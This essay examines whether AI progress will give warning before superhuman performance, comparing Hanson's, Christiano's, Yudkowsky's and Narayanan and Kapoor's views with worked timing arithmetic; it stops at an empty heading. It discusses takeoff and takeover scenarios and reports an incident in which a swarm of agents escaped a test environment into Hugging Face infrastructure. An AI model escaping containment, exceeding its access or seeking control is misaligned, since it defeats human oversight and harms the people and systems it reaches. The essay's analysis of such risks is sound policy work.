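# Whether AI progress will give early warning before superhuman performance appears

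## What early warning means and when it is enough

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and people who study it disagree about whether its progress will give early warning before it reaches superhuman performance, which means doing a task better than the best people do. They disagree about the capability trajectory, or how the abilities of the best AI systems will change over time on the way there. Governments, companies and the public can prepare if they can see those abilities improve in steps, but they may not learn what was coming until it has arrived if the last stretch is very fast or happens out of sight.

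Some people who expect visible steps conclude that society should wait, watch the trajectory, and give AI a higher priority as progress appears. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson, an economist, defended this policy by arguing that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent on it now cannot go elsewhere. Acting early also has other drawbacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists rules that only large firms can afford to follow and research that nobody then pursues. People easily underrate such drawbacks because they are spread out and slow to appear.

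Opponents of waiting reply that a fast transition would leave no time to carry out the new priorities. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which, if AI abilities leap suddenly, a government that waited for stronger evidence could be unprepared or find that nothing it does will help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the term and adds that AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Sarma and colleagues reduce the dispute to how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level on key cognitive tasks, and whether anyone can observe the improvement in time to respond.

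### Four meanings of "warning"

Early warning of superhuman AI may mean that the trend is measurable, that someone will interpret it correctly, that others will agree with that interpretation, or that enough time will remain to act. Each of the first three can be true without the next being true.

A clearly measurable trend can have more than one explanation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the figure to show how fast AI is taking over AI research. They think this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each gain speeds the next, though they call the evidence preliminary.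 Sarma and colleagues point out that automation could also grow without progress speeding up, because as AI research gets harder, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

Even people who work with AI tools can misjudge how much the tools help. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the experiment doesn't show how useful they are today, but it is still a reason to distrust impressions of progress that nobody has checked against measurements.

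Measurement can miss AI progress or lag behind it. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing it, as Chan and colleagues note. Existing reporting laws either do not cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they published an update to the first *International AI Safety Report* before the next yearly edition because one report a year could not keep up with the field.

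People who read the evidence correctly may also fail to convince others. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. In both cases researchers had evidence of harm, but calls for a higher standard of proof helped industry play down the urgency and delay regulation. Those delays did harm, but later action was still worth taking. If AI progress gives only a few years of warning, a delay that long could use up all of it.

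Disagreement about AI can also persist when no one has an interest in prolonging it. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risks. They also observe that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, but that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They attribute this partly to people disputing what a milestone means when it happens.

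Finally, agreement may come with too little time left, or institutions may use up the time that remains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Although officials already knew there was a pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration did not hold a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the trial results were announced. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

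### Warning time against response time

Two quantities decide whether a warning is enough. Warning time is the time between a sign that someone could act on and the event it announces. Response time is the time needed to notice the sign, agree on it, and finish the preparation it calls for. A warning is useful only if warning time exceeds response time:

*W* > *n* + *a* + *p*

Here *W* is the warning time, and *n*, *a* and *p* are the times for noticing, agreeing and preparing. The phrase "that someone could act on" matters because a curve in a company's private records gives a legislature no warning time until the legislature learns of it.

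Suppose that some measure of AI ability must grow 128-fold from its present level before a certain danger arises. Since 128 is 2 multiplied by itself seven times, the measure must double seven times. At seven months a doubling, that takes 49 months. At three and a half months a doubling, it takes about 25. Now suppose that the necessary preparation takes three years, or 36 months. It fits into the slower case with 13 months to spare and overruns the faster one by almost a year. The break-even pace is 36 divided by 7, a little over five months a doubling. (The slower pace is a realistic one: Sarma and colleagues cite roughly seven months as the doubling time, since 2019, of the length of research-like task that AI can complete.)

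Officials have to notice the trend and agree on it within the 13 spare months. If they wait for two doublings to convince them, 14 months will have passed and 35 will remain, so a 36-month preparation will finish a month late. That happens even though the trend was measurable from the first day and never sped up.

Assuming a steady pace could also overstate the warning time. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the seven doublings take about 28 months instead of 49. Nobody could tell this path from the steady one during the first seven months. The second doubling ends after about 12 and a half months, leaving only about 15. At that point, an observer who had extrapolated from the first doubling would expect another three years.

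The time needed to respond depends on what has to be prepared. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to demonstrated abilities, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Policies on jobs can follow observed job losses, but even they depend on unemployment insurance and retraining programmes that take years to legislate and set up. The same trend can therefore give one agency ample warning and another none. Some legal, institutional or physical safeguards against the misuse of very advanced AI can also take years to set up, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it would be too late to start preparing after the dangerous abilities appear.

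Faster technology does not automatically bring faster responses. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They worry that human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up along with the technology. They allow that AI advisers might help a good deal, but people would still have to understand the advice and institutions would still have to act on it. Physical work also limits how fast people can respond. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time.

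Governments can shorten response time by doing much of the agreeing, and some of the preparing, before any sign appears. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes "if-then" schemes for this, in which crossing a set threshold of dangerous ability triggers a set measure. States should know well before a threshold is crossed who will act, and with what authority and resources. Such schemes work only as well as their thresholds, which Sarma and colleagues warn are hard to specify in advance.

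### Superhuman in one field and in nearly all

Whether a warning was enough also depends on which event it was a warning of. Computers have long beaten people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. As Wilks (2019) explained in a lecture, this is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance across many domains. "Broadly superhuman" means that AI does better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

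In December 2026, AI exceeds people in some fields, notably parts of mathematics, but is not broadly superhuman. Chan and colleagues report that it writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it and completes AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. It still fails at some work that people can do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some of the company's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

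We can check the historical record for whether there was warning in fields that AI has already mastered, but we don't yet know whether there will be warning before broadly superhuman performance. The narrow successes may themselves be part of that warning. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect uneven progress, fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower where researchers depend on expensive or slow experiments, as in drug development. If they are right, superhuman performance in mathematics would not necessarily mean that drug development is next.

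AI research is an exception among the narrow fields because AI that was superhuman at it could speed up progress in all the others. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and Chan and colleagues think AI may automate it before most other work. The gap between narrow and broadly superhuman performance, which seems to provide warning time, might then close much faster than earlier progress had suggested.

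### Four views and what divides them

Much of the debate concerns takeoff, the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Hanson expects AI to advance in many small steps, as most technologies have, so that problems appear before it is too late and most preparation can wait. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects weaker systems to transform the world before stronger ones arrive, but he expects this to happen quickly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his forecast that world output will double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a sudden, local takeoff, known as "foom", in which one project outruns the rest of the world too fast for anyone to respond. Another view is that there may be plenty of signs but no "fire alarm", a sign that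 makes it common knowledge that acting on the danger is now acceptable.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A separate question is how much AI will speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to limit this effect, so that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. That would allow time for most proposed preparations, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave only months.

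Early warning also depends on where the early steps happen. Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth, which statisticians can track. Bostrom measures it by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, whether or not the systems have left the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues note that the two measures can diverge if abilities grow quickly inside AI companies before those companies deploy the systems. A takeoff could then be far advanced by Bostrom's measure while economic growth still looked normal.

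Even people who agreed on all of this could disagree about how much time a response would take. Hanson doubts that people must coordinate anything big ahead of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power once AI matches human experts, are feasible only if work on them begins before an intelligence explosion.

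## The view that progress will be visible and most preparation can wait

Robin Hanson agrees that AI will deserve a large effort at some point, but he doubts that the time has come. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that, as a rule, people should wait until a new technology exists in substantial form before planning for its problems. In his view, anyone who wants to start earlier has to show that AI is an exception. He examined possible exceptions on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in August 2017 and returned to them there in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* in 2022.

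### Hanson's reasons for waiting

Two of the reasons to wait, that people will know more later and that today's resources have other uses, would apply to any distant problem. The simplest other use is investment, since money that earns a return for several decades can then pay for far more analysis than it can today.

Hanson also argued that engineers can fix faults in advance because they work from a detailed plan, which nobody had for advanced AI in 2019. Engineers who design a nuclear plant go through the plans asking what would happen if this pipe burst or that strut broke, and then change the design. Most of the failures they imagine never occur, so Hanson accepted that people can usefully anticipate problems when they have such a plan. He compared early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction.

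Most technologies also go wrong on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent, small and local, so people could wait for them to happen before working out how to deal with them. Hanson expects most AI problems to appear in the same way. He thinks there are rare exceptions, such as a weapon that two rival countries would both be better off giving up by treaty.

Early alarm may also make later alarm less credible. Hanson's example is space colonization, which enthusiasts have said for 50 years should start now. When the time does come, people may wait too long because they have heard this so often. He contrasts these enthusiasts with computer security experts, who keep their credibility by making cautious claims that are roughly right. But Hanson also says most firms ignore the security experts, so credibility alone does not make people act on a warning.

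Hanson still thought that some people should work on the problem, because someone always has to ask whether it is time to build a research field, and they have to know the subject to answer. He thought that a dozen people could be enough, or perhaps 100 if the research was also interesting for other reasons. He also suggested that experts list the hard problems and track which ones AI could already handle, so that they could tell everyone else when to start building the field.

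### Why foom would justify an early start

Hanson (2017) expects people to keep AI largely under control, as they do organizations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, in Hanson's view, smarter. Yet people largely control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without knowing much about their inner workings. The people who run an organization also have a reason to take care, because losing control of it would hurt them. If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do a lot of damage before its government cut off supplies, but so could a general who planned a coup, and governments have long experience of guarding against coups.

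These checks work as long as the rest of the world is stronger than any one organization, and foom would break that condition. In Hanson's description, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's architecture, and the improved system helps the team find more. Within hours to months, the system is better at stealing resources or innovating than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could then sue it, compete with it or outvote it, so safety would depend on how the team had designed it. Since nobody can tell when or where foom might start, the design work would have to begin early.

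Hanson accepts this reasoning but gives foom a low probability. Even without foom, machines could soon become far smarter than people, and an economy full of them could grow much faster than today's. Foom would also require one small team to outrun every other team working on similar systems.

The only other good reason Hanson finds for a large early effort is the wish to keep control of all future generations. Every generation so far has lost control of the world to successors with different values, and future successors may be machines. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to act before those successors exist. Hanson thinks preventing this loss of control is very hard and perhaps not worth doing, and that AI is only one of many changes that could cause it.

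Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied with reasons for urgency that do not depend on foom. If AIs became much more capable than people, property rights might not hold, even if many competing firms had built the AIs. AIs could also take over the economy at a pace that was slow for them but fast for people, leaving people with a tiny share. Very capable AIs could learn to change people's beliefs and values, which property rights would not protect against. Giving an AI human values is also likely to make it more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs lack such values, AIs that have them may never catch up.

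Hanson's 2022 post contains a partial answer: AIs will have to compete with one another, and people will have their own AI advisers. Dai's points about property, the economy and persuasion describe ways AI could turn out badly without foom, but a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that work has to start now. The point about cost comes closer to showing this, because if unsafe designs have already taken the market, a safe one may arrive too late, however much money people then spend on it.

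### How lumpy progress has been

Hanson thinks foom is unlikely because it would take far lumpier progress than people have seen before. Some of his evidence is that the most-cited academic papers collect a relatively small fraction of all citations. He reports the same pattern in every field, even mathematics. If a few great ideas drove research, a few papers would collect most of the citations.

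Studies of innovation likewise find that most of it consists of small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. A big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads its effect over time. Hanson also recalls a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.

Sudden jumps in progress also tend to average out over a broad field. A breakthrough can transform one small technology but barely affect overall progress in a category as wide as energy or transport. "Mental tasks" is an even wider category, so an insight that suddenly raised performance on all of them would be bigger than anything in the history of energy or transport.

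The Go-playing program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, looked like a jump of this kind. Hanson admits it was a lump, but no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. He also cites an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used. That may explain the jump without making it easier to predict, because a company can suddenly increase the computing power it uses.

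The evidence is suggestive at best. Citations record how researchers give credit, so a paper with few citations could still have made a system much better. Hanson told the locomotive story from memory. He asked for better data on how much single innovations improve AI systems, and said he would change his mind if a new architecture could make a system 10 or 100 times better than its rivals.

Hanson's account of human evolution is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. He believes that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees. Our ancestors became somewhat better at watching others, copying them and making distinct sounds, which took them past a threshold at which culture could accumulate. Humans then took over the planet. If small changes in the brain had such large effects, some small improvements in AI could too.

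### How many steps remain

Lumpiness affects how likely an early surprise is, even when the average wait is long. Hanson's example is a technology that is 200 years away on average. Suppose that it will arrive in one single step, which is equally likely in any year. The chance is then 1 in 200 each year, and the chance of arrival within five years is

1 − *e*^(−5/200) ≈ 2.5%

Now suppose that it takes two steps of 100 years each on average. Both have to happen within the five years, and the chance falls to

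1 − *e*^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.12%

That is about a twentieth of the single-step figure. With a hundred steps of two years each, the chance is less than 1 in 10^100.

More steps also make the date easier to predict. If the steps are equal and independent, the standard deviation of the total wait is 200 years divided by the square root of the number of steps. For a hundred steps, that is 20 years, which fits Hanson's remark that smooth progress might take 10% more or less time than expected.

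However, all of these figures assume that someone is counting from the beginning, and smooth progress gives warning only to someone who knows roughly how many steps remain. If a hundred-step path has ten steps left, the chance of arrival within five years is about 0.03%. With five left it is 11%, and with two left it is 71%. An observer who has no idea how many steps remain has to average over every possibility from one to a hundred, which gives 2.5%. This is the same as the chance if the whole path were a single step, so the observer gains nothing from the smoothness of the path.

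Hanson saw this, so his case for waiting also depends on the claim that people can tell human-level AI is not close. He trusted researchers with decades of experience and asked them how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years. At the pace they reported, human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He gave less weight to surveys in which researchers predicted it in 40 or 50 years, because researchers asked when most people would lose their jobs gave dates about twice as far away.

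This estimate now looks less plausible. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that over five years, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus cut their average estimate of the time until human-level AI from about 50 years to about 5. Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, expects the full automation of remote work around 2045. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and would double the pace of science and technology. He gives 80% probability to a range of 3 to 100 years, which puts a century at the far end.

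Hanson acknowledged that his method, which uses past progress as a guide, works only while researchers keep working on similar problems with similar tools and incentives. Since 2019, the tools and the money behind them have changed a great deal. In an exchange with Dai, he also called Paul Christiano's forecast "crazy extreme". Christiano had given a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson offered to bet against this forecast and could still win, but forecasts like it no longer look extreme.

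### When waiting pays

The choice between starting now and waiting for a sign comes down to a comparison. Waiting pays when

*S* > *q* × *L*

Here *S* is the amount that waiting saves, *q* is the chance that the warning time is shorter than the response time, and *L* is the resulting loss that early preparation would have prevented.

Suppose that half of a $10 billion programme would address the wrong problem if it began today, so waiting saves $5 billion. Suppose also that preparation takes five years once a sign appears, and that being unprepared costs $1 trillion. Waiting then pays only if *q* is below 0.5%.

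If the danger arrives in a single step, no sign comes before it, and anyone who waits for one will be unprepared. If it arrives in two steps that take 100 years each on average, the first can serve as the sign. The second then has a 4.9% chance of following within five years, which makes the expected loss about $49 billion, too high to justify waiting. On a path of a hundred steps, an agency that starts preparing when ten remain has only a 0.03% chance of being too late. Its expected loss is under $0.3 billion, so waiting is reasonable. But if the agency has miscounted and only five steps remain when it thinks there are ten, the expected loss is $109 billion.

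Hanson can reply that early work would not have prevented much of the loss. If it would have prevented a twentieth of the loss, *L* falls to $50 billion and the expected loss from waiting to about $2.4 billion, so waiting is the better choice even on the two-step path. His comparison with the year 1000 supports this, since people with no idea of the eventual technology would prevent almost nothing. Someone who thinks human survival is at stake will put *L* so high that even a small benefit from early work justifies it. Hanson answers that effort should be divided among possible futures roughly by their probability, with some addition for extreme consequences. He warns that nobody can judge how extreme a future would be before studying it closely.

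In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that the rule also leads to different conclusions for different kinds of work. He agreed with Hanson that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. A decade of research might go to the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or someone else might have done it anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

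But Ord thought it equally plausible that some other early work was worth ten times as much as later work. Correcting a mistaken course helps more the sooner it happens, and people get more use out of training they finish early. Money can double in two or three decades of ordinary investment, but recruiting can grow much faster, and Ord suggests that an hour of early recruiting could bring a hundred hours of work later. He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly on setting a course and building capacity, and to do more direct research in the decades after. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule people should now be doing more direct research.

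Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues more firmly for starting early. The first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than those who join a crowd, and more people are likely to join later. The timing of each risk is also uncertain. If AI comes late, the world will have many years to spend money on making it safe, but if it comes early, only the work people do now can help. Cotton-Barratt's summary of the report concludes that people may be spending too little on the early scenarios, even though they are relatively unlikely.

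Hanson and Dai also disagreed about whether money spent later can make up for a late start. Hanson held that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it. Dai answered that skilled researchers, not funds, were the scarce resource, and that leaving a researcher idle today does not produce more researchers later. Some work also has to be done in sequence. Dai believed that the safest approaches to AI depended on solving hard philosophical problems, which could take a century, so that even a clear ten-year warning would come too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected to learn more from real systems. Ord lists long sequences of work as a reason to start early, but he is least sure of this reason because his examples from business suggest a delay of a couple of years at most.

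A research field takes longer than that to build. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Under Hanson's rule, people should build a field only when the time it takes roughly matches the time until they need it. In 2019 he could say that the two were far apart. If a field takes ten years to build and transformative AI is about twelve years away, as Ord's median implies, the two now roughly match, and by Hanson's rule people should build the field now.

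Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses will be left. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting too heavily on an early arrival, which supports part of Hanson's complaint.

### AI as a "normal technology"

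A newer argument for patience does not depend on AI being far away. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because each of three stages limits the pace. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to adopt the products and change how they work.

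Hanson expected warning because abilities would grow slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect time to respond even if abilities grow quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They say even an AI that improved itself would have to overcome obstacles outside its own design, and give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. They reject fast takeoff, and they see no use in planning for what might follow the advanced AI they describe. They point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

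So far the economic record supports them. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI now writes most code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for the result. AI has reduced the time spent on writing, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. Forecasts show a similar gap between the technology and its effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted the technology of the following years very accurately, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

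This evidence comes from companies that existed before the technology did. Yascha Mounk, who conducted the interview, objected that new companies could organize themselves around AI from the start and would need much less human judgement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, raises a more basic objection. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present judgements about what it cannot do will no longer hold. If that is right, years of slow adoption would be a poor guide to the years after that.

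The gap between ability and adoption also affects what counts as a warning sign. In 2019 Hanson suggested tracking how automated American jobs were, using official ratings of about 800 occupations. He had found that the pattern of automation barely changed in 20 years. Such an index could warn a labour ministry in good time, because it measures what the ministry cares about. But it could stay flat while AI learned to write most of the world's code, so it could fail to warn people concerned with what AI can do.

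Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system, meant to show when agents become able to have large effects in a given field. They also want governments to help make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A review in the law journal Jotwell goes further, concluding from their work that new safety laws against catastrophic AI would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets.

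Slow adoption by organizations does not protect against harms that don't depend on it. Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), argues that AI is normal in its effects on jobs but not in its risks, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, and he points to cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They explain that their argument about misuse has always been separate from their argument about adoption, and that it depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

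An AI can also do harm before anyone has deployed it. *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* (Ramos, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. This incident is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment rather than development, unless a test inside the company counts as deployment. If it does, deployment can happen within days of training, without the long delay that was supposed to leave time for a response.

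Kapoor and Narayanan cite software security as a precedent for coping with misuse. Tools that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders made better use of these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. Restricting the best models would gain little time, because models that anyone can download are at most months behind them.

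Governments usually need much longer than a few months to respond. Narayanan told Mounk that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among agencies, and he and Kapoor concede that the US government does these things badly. They therefore want this work to begin now, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and by helping hospitals and schools find their own security flaws. These measures don't depend on knowing how fast AI will improve, and most would also help against attackers without AI.

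## The view that weaker systems will come first but the warning will be short

Paul Christiano agrees with Hanson that AI will improve in many steps, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the debate. But Christiano expects the steps to come so quickly that only a few years may separate the first unmistakable effects of AI from the last.

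### The argument from weaker systems

*Arguments about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018) gives a short version of the argument. A worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one. Many groups will be trying to build extremely powerful AI, so someone will probably build a slightly less powerful system before anyone succeeds. That system will be almost as useful, and people will put it to work. By the time the stronger system arrives, the weaker one will already have transformed the world, and rivals will have systems nearly as good.

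Christiano reviewed other people's reasons for expecting a leap and answered several by pointing to a weaker system that would come first. He argued that an AI that can improve itself will follow a weaker AI that improved itself more slowly, and that if a very large training run could produce a sudden jump, somebody will have done a smaller run first.

He thought the best argument for a leap was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If the system just before powerful AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and takeoff would be fast. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skills such as doing science, whereas developers will try to make every system as useful as they can.

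The argument depends most on the claim that a slightly worse system will have nearly the same effect. Yudkowsky denied this, pointing out that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one and produced no useful power. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the historical pattern, but physicists had strong reasons to expect that jump, and he had found no comparable reasons for AI.

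### What "slow" means

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. An eight-year doubling needs growth of 9% a year, a four-year doubling 19%, and a two-year doubling 41%. In a fast takeoff, growth skips some of these intermediate rates.

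Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past economic change. He has compared it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. AI Impacts compares his definition with Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on that scale.

Tom Davidson, who modeled a "slow" takeoff, thinks "slow" is the wrong word for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

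### Why Christiano does not wait

Hanson and Christiano draw opposite conclusions from gradual progress because they disagree about its pace. On Hanson's imagined path of a hundred steps, each taking two years, an agency that notices when ten steps remain has about 20 years to prepare. If output instead doubles over four years and then again in one, an agency that waits for the first full year of 19% growth has three years to prepare before the one-year doubling begins. If preparation takes five years, the agency has to start before growth reaches 19%.

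A slow takeoff also changes the conditions in which people will have to act. Christiano wrote in 2018 that he imagined plans for advanced AI being carried out "in a world where everything is already going crazy", while people who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world much like the one around them. A government might already be coping with mass unemployment or a new kind of weapon when it has to decide about superhuman AI, though it might also have capable AI systems to help it.

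This partly supports Hanson's side, because a detailed plan made for the world of 2018 might be useless by the time anyone needed it. It also explains why gradual progress isn't automatically safe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well than a sudden one, but not unambiguously safer, since large economic and social changes would come before the greatest danger.

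### Whether economic output would show it

Statisticians can track world output, but AI could grow very quickly for years before the total showed much. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year, that AI output simply adds to theirs, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 units to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. The years before that look like this:

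| Years before the first one-year doubling begins | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 100.4 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Someone who tracked AI output alone would see it triple every year from the start. In total output, the extra 2.4% could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. The 7.1% would be hard to miss, but by then only two years would remain.

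Total output nearly doubles, from 101 units to 200, in the four years before the one-year doubling. With ordinary growth of 3% a year in the rest of the economy, it would more than double, so this case just qualifies as a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grew 3.5-fold each year, total output would rise only about 1.8-fold over those four years and the takeoff would count as fast, though the two cases would feel much the same to people living through them.

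Christiano used the tripling example to answer a critic who thought AI might have no major effect on the economy until just before it became transformative. He believed AI output was already growing faster than threefold a year. But he expected AI and people to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI would affect total output earlier. The critic thought this extra output would be too small to matter.

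Christiano was never very confident in a slow takeoff, and he became less so. In exchanges around his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he gave about a 30% chance that output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10% to 20% chance of the more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky imagined. He later raised the first estimate to between 40% and 50% and lowered the second to below 10%. Most of his probability of a fast takeoff had moved to cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, like the two above.

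Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic growth as the gauge. He argues that preparation should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would lead to both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow them after different delays. Companies need years to adopt a technology widely enough to change world output, while an AI seeking control would only need to neutralize its opponents. Kokotajlo notes that European powers dominated the world's oceans by 1700, before world economic growth had noticeably accelerated.

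Christiano disagreed, replying that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one system and speed up the economy before a much better system existed. This is plausible for software but less so for work that needs new factories, permits or trained staff. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy until AI is capable enough to get around the rules.

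Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by what people want to know about it, such as whether smaller accidents come first, whether the people in charge understand the risk, and whether several groups have comparable systems. A chart of world output doesn't show these things. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen’s Shortform*, also complains that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts, even as Christiano defines them.

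Some economists now expect output to lag much further behind AI than Christiano did. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI abilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies for the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation, which would double output in 14 to 18 years. If they are right, AI could become broadly superhuman before output doubled over four years, and a government waiting for that doubling would get no warning.

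### Christiano's warning in 2026

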